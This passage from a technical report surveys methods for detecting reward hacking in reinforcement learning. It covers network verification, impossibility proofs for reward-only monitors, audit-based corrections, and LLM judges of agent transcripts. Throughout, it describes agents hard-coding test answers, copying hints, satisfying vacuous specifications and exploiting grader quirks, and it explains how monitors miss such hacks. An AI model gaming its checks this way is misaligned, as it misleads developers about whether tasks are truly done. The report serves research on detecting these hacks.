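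| Networks | Parameters | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

The VGG16 result covers only small changes to particular images, not photographs in general. The solver proved that slightly changing certain pixels, or in some instances all 150,528 input values, would not change the network's answer. Even a very large network can behave almost linearly in a small enough region, which leaves the solver few separate cases to check.

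Transformers, the design behind current language models, were harder to verify even though the ones tested were tiny. Their attention mechanism multiplies values together and uses functions that don't divide into a few straight pieces. The benchmark used models already cut down to two or three layers with three attention heads, with one kind of layer replaced by a simpler one. Each property allowed every pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range.

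Another tool, ACT, received credit for all 200 transformer instances, although it came tenth overall. This may be a real advance, but a wrong proof would probably have gone unnoticed. The competition penalizes a wrong proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's proposers had removed almost every instance with a known counterexample. They warn that the benchmark may fail to expose tools that make false claims.

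Verification tools sometimes return incorrect results. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses bounds without branching, solved 46% of the instances but received 14 penalties for incorrect results, all on networks built from 3-SAT formulas. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty elsewhere. The mathematics of bounds rules out false proofs, but rounding errors and software bugs can still produce them. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding prevented them from fully guaranteeing Reluplex's results. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

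The share of instances solved also depends on how the organisers chose them. Participants vote on which benchmarks count, and several are years old, so teams can tune their tools to them. On a new set of 60 instances that deliberately included many hard ones, α,β-CROWN solved 38.

None of the benchmarks described tests a language model acting as an agent. The closest one tests sentence classifiers, such as one that recognises when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verification tool then examines a separate classifier with about 4,000 parameters. The two best tools solved all 1,080 instances, but their proofs cover only the classifier, not the language model.

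### From one decision to a whole episode

The verification described so far covers a single decision. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification and consider it the most mature kind. A typical property is that a robot with an obstacle directly ahead never chooses to go forward. The solver needs only the policy network, because the property doesn't depend on what happens after the action.

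Reward hacking often isn't visible in a single decision. Each left turn by the boat in the lagoon was legitimate, and a property that forbade left turns would also forbid normal racing. The problem was that the boat kept turning and never finished the race. To rule that out, a solver has to check whole episodes, which Marzari and colleagues call multi-step verification.

This requires a model of the environment that predicts the next state from the current state and action. For the boat, the model would need to include its steering and speed, the other boats and the reappearing targets. For a coding agent, it would have to include the file system and every program the agent can run. If the model is wrong, the proof may not apply to the real system.

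Errors in the bounds also build up over time. Suppose a boat starts within 1 metre of the centre of a channel, and at each step the policy steers it halfway back to the centre. After ten steps it is within a millimetre of the centre. A crude calculation uses only the range of positions (−1 to 1) and the range of corrections (−0.5 to 0.5), ignoring which correction goes with which position, so it gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next position. After ten steps the calculated range extends almost 58 metres either side, and the solver can't show that the boat stays in the channel.

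Practical tools use tighter bounds than this, but Marzari and colleagues report that the excess still grows with the number of steps. Solvers can compensate by dividing the starting range into smaller parts, but this takes more computation.

Specifying a property of a whole episode requires a language that can express time. Linear temporal logic has operators for "always" and "eventually", so a developer could require that the boat eventually crosses the finish line. The solver converts this requirement into a small state machine that tracks progress towards it, then examines every combination of an environment state and a state of that machine.

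The tracker needs only two states to record whether the boat has finished a race. If the boat must visit ten checkpoints in any order, the tracker has to record which ones it has visited, which takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states. An environment with a million states would then have about a billion combinations of environment state and tracker state. Marzari and colleagues conclude that this growth makes formal verification intractable for long episodes or environments with many variables.

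They found no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification, so the 94% figure has no equivalent for whole episodes. They also describe verifying policies that have memory or are built on transformers as an open problem, because their behaviour depends on the whole history of an episode. A solver that includes impossible histories may report a counterexample that the agent would never encounter.

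### Proving one step that repeats

There is a way to prove something about an episode of any length without following it step by step. Suppose a function $B$ assigns each state a number, that $B(s) \geq 0$ only for safe states, and that a solver can prove

$$B(s_t) \geq 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; B(s_{t+1}) \geq 0$$

for every state in the range. An agent that starts with $B \geq 0$ then stays safe forever, because each step leads to another state where the same argument applies. Control engineers call $B$ a barrier function. A related tool, the Lyapunov function, must fall at every step, so it can show progress towards a goal. For the boat, it might be the remaining distance to the finish, which the circling policy would fail to reduce.

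The 2026 competition included 12 instances of this kind for simple control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network combined a learned barrier function with the policy and a model of the system. α,β-CROWN solved all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. It also solved all 80 instances of a Lyapunov benchmark for a simulated flying robot, although a small network replaced the robot's real dynamics.

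Developers still have to find a suitable function. They often train another network to serve as one, which a solver must then verify as well. Marzari and colleagues say that such methods shift the burden of verification without removing it.

### Accepting a small chance of failure

When a complete proof takes too much computation, a developer can instead bound how often the policy fails. The simplest method is to test random states. If the policy takes no forbidden action in 3,000 random states, the developer can be 95% confident that it would take one in fewer than 0.1% of states drawn the same way. The same calculation applies to reading a random sample of episodes. More elaborate methods combine sampling with bound propagation.

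Approximate methods can be much faster than exact ones. Marzari and colleagues compare methods that try to map the whole region of inputs on which a policy makes a forbidden choice, which would help a developer locate the problem. On a collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a probabilistic one took 0.3 seconds and mapped 90.5% of the region with an error of 0.06%. On LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the approximate methods mapped only about three quarters of the region and took 12 to 85 seconds.

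But a small chance of failure per decision can become a large one per episode. If a policy has a 0.1% chance of taking a forbidden action at each step, and the steps are independent, it has a 63% chance of taking at least one in an episode of 1,000 steps. The limit also applies only to the distribution of states that the developer sampled. A policy influences which states it reaches, and a hacking policy may repeatedly return to states that were rare in the sample, as the boat did with its lagoon. A complete proof over the same range would cover every state in it, including the rare ones.

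### Blocking actions as they happen

A shield is a separate program that checks each action the policy proposes and allows, changes or rejects it according to a rule. If the shield is correct and the agent can't bypass it, the agent never takes a forbidden action, whatever the policy has learned, so nobody needs to prove anything about the policy network.

A shield for a coding agent could block any change to the test files. This would prevent one type of hack, and the shield would be simple enough to check thoroughly. It would not stop the hard-coded prime program, which leaves the tests alone. A shield also needs a model of the environment if the danger lies several steps ahead. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small environments with a limited number of distinct states.

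### Proofs about ordinary code

Solvers for neural networks differ from tools for proving properties of ordinary software, such as the checker that assigns the reward. People or AI systems write software proofs step by step in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows. Until recently, the main cost was expert labour.

Formally verifying software now takes far less work, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had Anthropic's model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work had previously taken experts years, which made it impractical for most projects.

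The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed them random data to see whether they crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the researchers automatically converted these tests into specifications, for which Claude then wrote proofs. The proof covers all inputs up to 64 megabytes, including those a fuzz test would not try. While working on the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

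Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports that the proofs total 180 million lines. OpenNET gives a typical figure of 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that this makes them a good task for language models, because the proof checker rejects any nonsense a model writes and the model has to try again.

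According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover 239 specified entry points and a model of the processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs exit normally without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of their own internal checks, but this does not prove that the libraries are secure overall.

Making proofs easier to produce could help against reward hacking by making checkers harder to break. For example, a proof that an agent can't crash the checker or corrupt its memory rules out earning reward that way. But a checker can work exactly as written and still reward the wrong thing. The checker in the prime example runs three tests and gives a reward of 1 if all three pass. Even with a proof that it does this correctly, the hard-coded program would still earn the reward.

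A developer could go further and reward the agent only for code that comes with a proof of correctness. The hard-coded prime program would then earn no reward, because there is no valid proof that it returns the *n*th prime for every *n*. Kleppmann would prefer such proofs to having people review AI-generated code. However, Yao (2026) notes in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified code is still expensive enough to be rare in production, even though language models can speed up the work.

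Deciding what to prove still takes a lot of work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck is now writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. Anthropic's project could reuse existing fuzz tests because almost every program should avoid crashing. "Returns the *n*th prime" is also easy to specify, but most requests to a coding agent are much vaguer, and a proved property may still not capture what the designers wanted.

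Making proofs easier to write also does not remove the computation needed to verify a neural network. A 2017 proof about one of the aircraft networks had to cover tens of thousands of cases, and it would still have to if a language model wrote it. AI can reduce this computation indirectly by helping people build better solvers, as it did with Vibecheck. But neither Vibecheck's results nor Anthropic's proofs extend to the network inside a language-model agent. A solver would need a precise description of the hack and a way to handle a very large transformer over a long episode.

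## What can no detector learn from the reward alone?

A hack and a genuine success can earn the same reward, so a detector needs some other information about the true objective to tell them apart. More reviewers, better statistics and faster solvers would each ease one of the limits described so far, but this one would remain even with unlimited labour and computing power.

Moya and colleagues prove this for checkers that accept or reject each response. Their monitor has access to every prompt, response and reward from training, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients at every step. It can compute anything from this record, but its only feedback on correctness is the checker's verdicts.

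### Four programs, three of them accepted

Take the prime-number task, with visible tests for inputs of 5, 10 and 100, and suppose the agent can write only four programs. The checker accepts three of them and rejects the one that returns 2*n*. If the checker never rejects a correct program, the rejected one must be wrong. Each of the other three could still be right or wrong, which leaves $2^3 = 8$ possible worlds. Here are three of them.

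| Program | Checker | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for primes and counts them | Accepts | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Returns three hard-coded answers | Accepts | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Looks up *n* in a stored list of the first 100 primes | Accepts | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Returns 2*n* | Rejects | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Now run the same training in worlds 1 and 2, with the same starting network and the same random choices:

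1. The policies are identical, so both runs produce the same first program.
2. The checker is identical, so both programs get the same reward.
3. The training algorithm uses only that reward, so it makes the same update in both runs.
4. The updated policies are identical too, and the argument repeats for the next step.

The two records stay identical however long training lasts. World 1 contains no hacks and world 2 does, but a monitor that raises an alarm in one also raises it in the other. If the monitor or the training involves chance, the probabilities match:

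$$\Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{world 2}) = \Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{world 1}).$$

The left side is the monitor's detection rate and the right side is its false-alarm rate. A monitor that detects hacking in 90% of runs in world 2 would also raise a false alarm in 90% of runs in world 1.

Knowing that hacks exist doesn't reveal which programs are hacks. Worlds 2 and 3 both contain hacks, but every accepted program has opposite labels in the two worlds. A monitor that calls the hard-coded program a hack is right in world 2 and wrong in world 3. On any accepted program, the monitor has at least a 50% chance of error in one of these worlds.

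The third result is that no rule based only on the record can guarantee an improvement in both world 2 and world 3, even if it tries to reduce hacking without identifying it first. Suppose the policy writes the searching program 30% of the time, the hard-coded one 40%, the stored list 10% and the rejected one 20%. If training moves 10 percentage points from the hard-coded program to the searching one, it raises correct answers in world 2 from 30% to 40% and lowers hacks from 50% to 40%. In world 3, the same change lowers correct answers from 50% to 40% and raises hacks from 30% to 40%.

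Penalties on how far the policy moves from the original have the same limitation. Moya and colleagues show that if the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy is $K$, the probability of a hack can change by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 allows a change of up to 10 percentage points, which is a useful guarantee if the original policy seldom hacked. But the penalty doesn't control the direction of the change, and it limits improvement as much as deterioration.

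Reward can also rise whether correctness improves or declines. In a simulated one-step task, Moya and colleagues started each policy with two thirds of its responses accepted and varied how many of those were hacks. Reward rose every time. Correctness also rose when hacks began as 10% of accepted responses, but it rose and then fell when they began as 30%, and fell throughout when they began as 50%. Hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so a large initial share can help make them more common.

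### Which assumptions matter

The proof is short and hard to fault, so its practical importance depends on its assumptions. One is that the checker accepts every correct response. Real checkers don't always do this, as the faulty tests in *EvilGenie* showed. Dropping the assumption doesn't help the monitor, because it only adds possible worlds to a set that still includes the indistinguishable ones.

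Another assumption is that the record contains no other feedback on correctness, but hidden tests provide some. A test with an input of 50 shows that the hard-coded program is wrong, which eliminates four of the eight worlds. A test with an input of 200 (the answer is 1,223) shows that the stored list is wrong and eliminates two more. The remaining two worlds differ on whether the searching program is correct. Further tests can't prove it correct, because it might fail on an input that nobody tried.

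The proof depends most on the assumption that every assignment of correctness allowed by the checker is possible. The record includes the prompt, which asks for the *n*th prime. Anyone who understands the prompt can see that three fixed answers are not a solution, and someone who also checks the searching program can rule out every world except world 2. The proof does not use the prompt's wording to rule out worlds. Moya and colleagues say that a monitor may succeed on a particular task, and that knowledge of what the task requires can exclude the worlds their argument needs.

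The results therefore don't limit what a person or language model can detect by reading and understanding the task. They do explain why spending more time on reward curves would not help, while reading the code might. Even someone who understands the task may be unable to tell which of several possible worlds is the actual one. A request to make a document clearer doesn't determine which of three rewrites is right, and Wen and colleagues found that people can accept wrong programs even when they can run them.

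Heuristic detectors also depend on outside information, though this dependence is easier to overlook. Even an isolation forest given just the rewards works only if hacks produce unusual rewards and legitimate episodes don't, which is an assumption about the true objective.

### When other sources of feedback are enough

Nine years earlier, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) made a similar argument about the agent rather than a monitor. Its example is a household robot that receives the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, perhaps because the water has short-circuited its reward sensor. But the robot can't rule out that the shower reward is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is faulty.

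The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the errors change so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. Any policy's worst-case shortfall is therefore at least half the largest shortfall a policy could have. Even when at most two states can give false rewards, an agent that reasons carefully about which rewards to trust can still do almost as badly as possible in some environments.

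Everitt and colleagues also work out what extra information would let the agent learn the true reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent sees the reward for a state only while it is in that state, so no other observation can contradict a false one. Suppose it can also learn about a state's reward from other states, as it would if a person sometimes evaluated a situation the agent wasn't in. If at most $q$ states give false readings, the agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can observe either from a state known to give correct readings or from more than $2q$ states, because most of those $2q$ or more readings must be correct.

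If at most one of three checkers is wrong about any given response, a majority vote among them will always be right. But a developer needs some reason other than the votes to believe that only one can be wrong. Three test suites written by the same person or language model could easily omit the same case.

### Auditing some of the responses

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose auditing some accepted responses to find out whether they are correct. Each audit rules out every world inconsistent with its result. Training can then move the policy away from the hacks that the audits reveal.

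Doing this directly can have a side effect. Hacks and correct responses depend on the same network parameters, so making hacks less likely may make correct responses less likely too. To avoid this, the researchers adjust the correction. Let $g$ be the gradient of the probability of acceptance, which is the direction in which training on the reward pushes the parameters, and $h$ the gradient of the probability of an audited hack. The correction added to the update is

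$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g^\top h}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. The term subtracted from $h$ removes the part that lies along $g$, so the correction leaves the rate at which acceptance grows unchanged. If the checker accepts every correct response, any probability that the correction takes from hacks must then go to correct responses. The formal guarantee also requires exact gradients, audits that cover all the hacks the policy produces, and a correction strong enough to outweigh the reward's pressure towards hacking.

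They tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the reward code checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the right last pair and at least one mistake before it, so copying the hint was a hack. Each run trained on 320 responses, and the results are averages over five runs.

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Hacks |
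|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Checker's reward only | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Direct correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Adjusted correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Direct correction | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Adjusted correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The audits made a very large difference. The adjustment barely changed the final result, but it helped earlier in training. After five of the 20 rounds, with every accepted response audited, the adjusted correction had reached 85.0% correct and the direct one 65.6%. With a quarter of accepted responses audited, the adjusted method needed 72 audits per run on average, compared with 293 for full auditing.

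It is less clear how many audits a realistic task would need. Copying the hint was the obvious hack here, so a few labels could teach the model to avoid nearly all hacks. A program computed the correct answers, so the audits took no human time and were never wrong. A person spending ten minutes on each audit would need 12 hours for 72 audits, but almost 2,500 hours to audit a quarter of a run of 59,000 accepted episodes. Training would also keep rewarding any hacks the auditors missed, and might gradually favour those kinds of hack.

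### Could a better reward make detection unnecessary?

Developers would have less need for detectors if they could design a proxy reward that no policy could hack. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost impossible if all stochastic policies are allowed, meaning all policies that choose actions with some set of probabilities. In their summary, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. The full theorem also makes an exception for two rewards that rank all policies in the same order, but a proxy that meets this condition is effectively the true reward.

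A cleaning robot's owner values all three rooms equally, but the proxy reward counts only the attic and bedroom. This proxy is unhackable if the robot can only clean or skip each room, but it becomes hackable if the robot can clean a room with some probability.

| Policy | Expected proxy return | Expected true return |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the kitchen and nothing else | 0 | 1 |
| Clean the attic half the time and nothing else | 0.5 | 0.5 |

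Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the proxy has become hackable.

A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. For the robot's three rooms, the weights are (1, 1, 0) under the proxy and (1, 1, 1) under the true reward. These vectors point in different directions, so some change in behaviour must raise one sum and lower the other. One such change is to do the attic slightly more often and cut back on the kitchen by twice that amount. If a policy's probabilities can all move slightly up or down, it can always make a small version of this change.

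Because a small change is enough, the theorem still holds under many restrictions on the policies. Skalse and colleagues show that it holds when developers consider only policies that are close to the best, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in each state.

Restricting the robot to a finite list of policies can help because it removes the small steps between them. Skalse and colleagues state that any finite list has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that the policies can't all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action in each state, a condition missing from the original statement. Two policies, for instance, always lie on one line, and a proxy that isn't constant either ranks them as the true reward does or reverses them.

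Knowing that a safe proxy exists also doesn't help a developer find it. If the robot can only clean or skip each of three rooms, it has just eight policies, but a proxy that counts only the attic is still hackable.

The theorem is a weak guide to how much hacking will occur, because it counts any reversal, however small, and includes policies that training would probably never reach. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes. A policy that solves climate change might have a low proxy return and a high true return, but training is unlikely to move the agent from that policy to a worse one. They suggest that later work should ignore small reversals or weight each one by how likely training is to encounter it.

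### A specification is also information about the objective

Unlike a monitor that sees only rewards, a solver examines the policy network directly. This does not help it tell worlds 1 and 2 apart, because the record in the proof by Moya and colleagues already includes the policy's parameters. Anything the solver can prove from the network and the checker, such as that the agent's program always passes the three visible tests, it can prove in both worlds. To separate them, someone has to give the solver a specification that contains more than the checker does.

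A specification that fully described what the designers want would distinguish every hack from every real success, but the designers could then have used it as the reward. If the specification is incomplete, an agent may be able to satisfy it and still fail the true objective.

The first half of this argument has exceptions. A complete specification might be too slow to check after every episode, or too demanding for an untrained agent to learn from. A developer could then train on a simpler proxy and save the full specification, such as "returns the *n*th prime for every *n*", for a final check. For most tasks, though, nobody has a complete specification.

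*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes rewarding a model for code that a verification tool could prove correct. Some specifications were too weak to capture the task, and the model satisfied them with code that returned a constant or did nothing. Others came with helper functions that already contained the answer, and the model called those functions. The proofs were valid, so the tool had worked correctly. The researchers planned to filter the training data for specifications that were faithful to the task and didn't give away the answer.

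Language models can write both programs and specifications, but this doesn't remove the problem. A specification copied from a program's behavior adds no information about what the program should do. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) asked models to write specifications for incorrect programs. Only about a quarter of the programs received one that was both valid in form and consistent with the requirements. In a smaller number of cases, the specification let the incorrect program pass, more often because the program had misled the model than because the specification was too weak. In two groups of programs, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 38 misled specifications and 25 weak ones.

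Weak specifications are common too. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of an assertion that a list's length is at least zero, which is true of every list. The study tested whether assertions hold for correct programs and whether they reject faulty versions. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, scored 0.63 on the first measure and 0.26 on the second. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) recommends separately measuring whether a tool accepts a proof and whether the specification means what its author intended.

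Proofs about whole episodes also need an accurate model of the environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the result on hackable rewards to environment models. If the set of policies is large enough, a model will rank some pair in the wrong order unless it ranks all policies as the real environment does or rates them all equally. The possible size of this mistake grows quickly with episode length. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model's predicted probabilities for the next state are off by at most 0.001 in total. Over an effective length of 10 steps, the paper's simplest bound limits the mistake to about 0.1, or 1% of the maximum return. Over 100 steps, the limit is about 10, or 10% of the maximum.

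### What a partial specification can catch

A specification doesn't have to be complete to be useful. "Never edits the test files" is far easier to write than a full description of good software, and it needs no knowledge of the particular task. It also catches a substantial share of the hacks in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*

*SpecRL* (2026) uses partial rules of this kind while training a model to write specifications for existing programs. The model gets no reward if it changes the program or adds an assumption that bypasses the proof. It also gets none for a specification that guarantees only "true", which any program satisfies, or that applies only when "false" holds, which never happens. Without these penalties, an empty specification that passes could receive more reward than a serious attempt that fails.

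Breaking a well-chosen rule of this kind is evidence of a hack, but obeying it is very weak evidence that there is none. The hard-coded prime program leaves the test files alone, as did nearly all the hacks Gabor and colleagues found. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes another hack the rule would miss, in which models asked to infer a general rule from labelled examples instead listed each example's label. The checker accepted these lists because it tested only the labels.

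Even a broken rule is evidence of reward hacking only if the rule reflects what the designers really want. A narrower rule against changing the tests before the final run would have allowed Gemini's harmless deletions of the test script, but someone had to understand those deletions before writing that rule.

A developer can add a partial rule to the reward, as *SpecRL* does, or keep it separate and use it only to flag episodes. Adding the rule discourages the hacks it covers but also makes it part of the proxy. The agent can then earn full reward with any hack that obeys the rule, and checking the rule again won't reveal those hacks.

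## Do newer automated methods escape these limits?

A language model can read both the task and the episode, and it can read far more episodes than a person can. Many researchers therefore use model judges instead of human reviewers. Others redesign the environment or the checker so that nobody has to interpret a transcript.

### Six judges and 5,021 examples

Quan and colleagues tested six models as judges on 5,021 examples from six public datasets. Each example contains a task and one response, from a short answer to a long episode with many tool calls. The judge reads the text and returns a probability from 0 to 100 that the response is a hack. A score of 50 or more counts as a flag. About half of the examples are hacks.

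Two of the datasets, MALT and TRACE, consist of agents' tool-use transcripts. The last two columns compare accuracy on these two with accuracy on the other four.

| Judge | AUROC | False positive rate | Accuracy, other datasets | Accuracy, tool-use transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 96.1% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (not tested on MALT) | 0.960 | 9.4% | | |
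| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 91.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 88.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 73.6% | 83.0% |

The best judges make few errors overall, but most of Gemini's alarms would still be false if hacks were rare. Its accuracy and false positive rate imply that it caught about 89% of the hacks. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 29% if 1% of episodes were hacks and about 4% if 0.1% were, compared with 12% and 1.3% for the six-detector ensemble.

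Results are worse on agents' transcripts, which make up the MALT and TRACE datasets. For the four strongest models tested on all six datasets, accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower on these two than on the others, and recall was 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that the cause is unclear, because these transcripts differ from the other examples in several ways, including length, format and the kinds of hack they contain. They also excluded anything longer than 32,000 tokens, which removed more than a quarter of the MALT transcripts they had selected. The results therefore don't cover the longest episodes, which people have the least time to read.

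Quan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model as a judge on labelled hacks, each time leaving one dataset out of training and testing on it. Training raised the average AUROC from 0.859 to 0.895, but lowered it from 0.869 to 0.729 on one dataset. A developer with a new kind of task couldn't know in advance whether such training would help or hurt.

### Judging episodes in groups

Hacks were much harder for model judges to detect in TRACE, a dataset by Deshpande and colleagues with 517 transcripts, 268 of which contain hacks. GPT-5.2 had the best detection score of the six models tested, 45%, when it read the transcripts one at a time. Flipping a coin for each transcript would score about 50%, and calling every transcript honest would score about 33%.

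The judges mostly erred by missing hacks. When Claude Opus 4.5 read transcripts one at a time, it never flagged an honest one, but it found very few of the hacks. Deshpande and colleagues read some of the judges' explanations and found three recurring mistakes: judges called a transcript honest because the user had accepted the work, called it honest because the agent had openly admitted taking a shortcut, or dismissed a hack as merely poor engineering. METR had a similar problem when its analysis agents adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about.

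Showing the judge several transcripts together raised GPT-5.2's score to 63%, and groups of ten raised Claude's by 34 points. Most of the gain came from moving from one transcript to five. With several transcripts, the judge can compare a suspicious choice with how other agents behaved. Many training algorithms already produce several attempts at each task, which would form natural groups.

Grouping transcripts faces two obstacles in a real training run. The models were better at naming the kind of hack when 90% of a group was honest than when 25% was, so grouping may help least once most attempts are hacks. Long episodes also don't fit in the models' context windows. Deshpande and colleagues stopped at ten transcripts because several models could read only 200,000 tokens at once, and many of the transcripts METR investigated ran to millions of tokens.

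The 45% is hard to reconcile with the results of Quan and colleagues, whose much cheaper judges reached about 80% accuracy on TRACE and MALT combined. The two studies used different prompts and scores, and MALT may be easier. Either way, a judge's measured accuracy seems to depend heavily on how researchers set up the test.

### Judging actions without the reasoning

An agent's reasoning often reveals what it is trying to do. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much judges rely on that reasoning. The researchers had GPT-5.4 score three versions of 3,632 transcripts in which agents had hacked command-line tasks. The first version was complete, the second had its reasoning rewritten to remove any mention of hacking, and the third contained only the agent's actions and their results. They compared the scores with those of 2,352 honest transcripts.

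| What the judge sees of each hack | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false positive rate | Precision if 1% are hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.968 | 82% | 14% |
| Reasoning without mentions of hacking | 0.947 | 62% | 11% |
| Actions and results only | 0.917 | 44% | 8% |

The precision column is calculated from the recall. The AUROC falls only slightly while recall almost halves. This can happen because the AUROC also includes performance at thresholds that few developers could use in practice, since they flag a large share of honest episodes.

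The fall may not be typical, because a prompt had told the agents to look for ways to pass without solving the task, and their reasoning probably discussed hacking more openly than usual. The honest transcripts also seem to have kept their reasoning in all three comparisons, since their average score never changes. A judge might score them differently if their reasoning were removed as well.

Quan and colleagues found a smaller effect on a set of 800 examples. Removing the reasoning lowered Qwen Flash's AUROC from 0.977 to 0.950 and left GPT-5 Nano's unchanged. In a separate test with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849, possibly because a weak judge is easily swayed by an agent's account of its own work.

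They also tested shortening long transcripts by having a model copy out the most suspicious passages and showing the judge only those. This worked almost as well as reading everything when Qwen Flash did both jobs (AUROC 0.958). When GPT-5 Nano chose the passages for Qwen Flash, the AUROC fell to 0.879, because the judge can't use evidence that the first model leaves out.

### Tracing a hack back to its start

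All these judges classify an episode as a hack or not. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a detection agent to find out when hacking began.

In rubric-based training, a language model scores each response against a list of criteria, and its score is the reward. This allows training on tasks that have no automatic checker, such as giving medical advice. However, any quirk in the scoring model, such as a tendency to give self-praising responses higher scores, also becomes part of the reward.

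Real quirks are hard to study because nobody knows exactly what they are, so Wang and colleagues added known ones. Their proxy reward was

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary score against the criteria and $b$ is 1 if the response has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were self-praise, certain words, a friendly closing tone and a fixed three-part format. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in eight combinations of feature and task, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six of them.

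Wang and colleagues recorded both scores, so they could estimate when each hack began. They defined the start as the first training step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature had each passed a threshold. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds, using the most common starting step as the reference and the earliest and latest as the range.

The detection agent receives only the prompts, responses, criteria and overall scores. It first compares responses from early and late in training and guesses which feature has changed. It counts how often that feature appears at several points in between, sampling more densely where the count starts to rise. The table compares its estimates with those of a general coding agent (Claude Code running Opus) and a simple monitor that reads three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps without comparing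 the steps.

| Task and added feature | Reference onset (range) | Detection agent | Claude Code | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Health, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | No alarm |
| Health, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | No alarm |
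| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | No alarm |

The detection agent was within 16 steps of the reference in five of six runs. In the sixth, it was 82 steps late but still inside the range, because the format hack developed gradually. The simple monitor missed half the hacks, and showing it the scores did not help. A friendly closing line looks harmless in any single response and becomes suspicious only when it starts to appear in nearly all of them.

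The method fails if the agent searches too little. In an early trial with a different model, the agent mainly compared the first and last steps and reported that hacking began at step 631, where the hack was already obvious. The reference answer was step 116. Limiting the number of searches often made estimates late in the same way, though allowing more searches did not always improve them.

The agent could also get the timing right but misidentify the hack. In the health run that rewarded certain words, it blamed response length, although its evidence included the rewarded phrase "feel free". A developer who acted on that diagnosis might add a length limit without fixing the real problem.

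Wang and colleagues tested the detectors only on the six runs that contained hacking. They had two runs without it but don't report results for them, so the agent's false alarm rate is unknown. Each run had just one added feature, which left a visible trace in the text. Hacks that change the substance of an answer may be much harder to detect.

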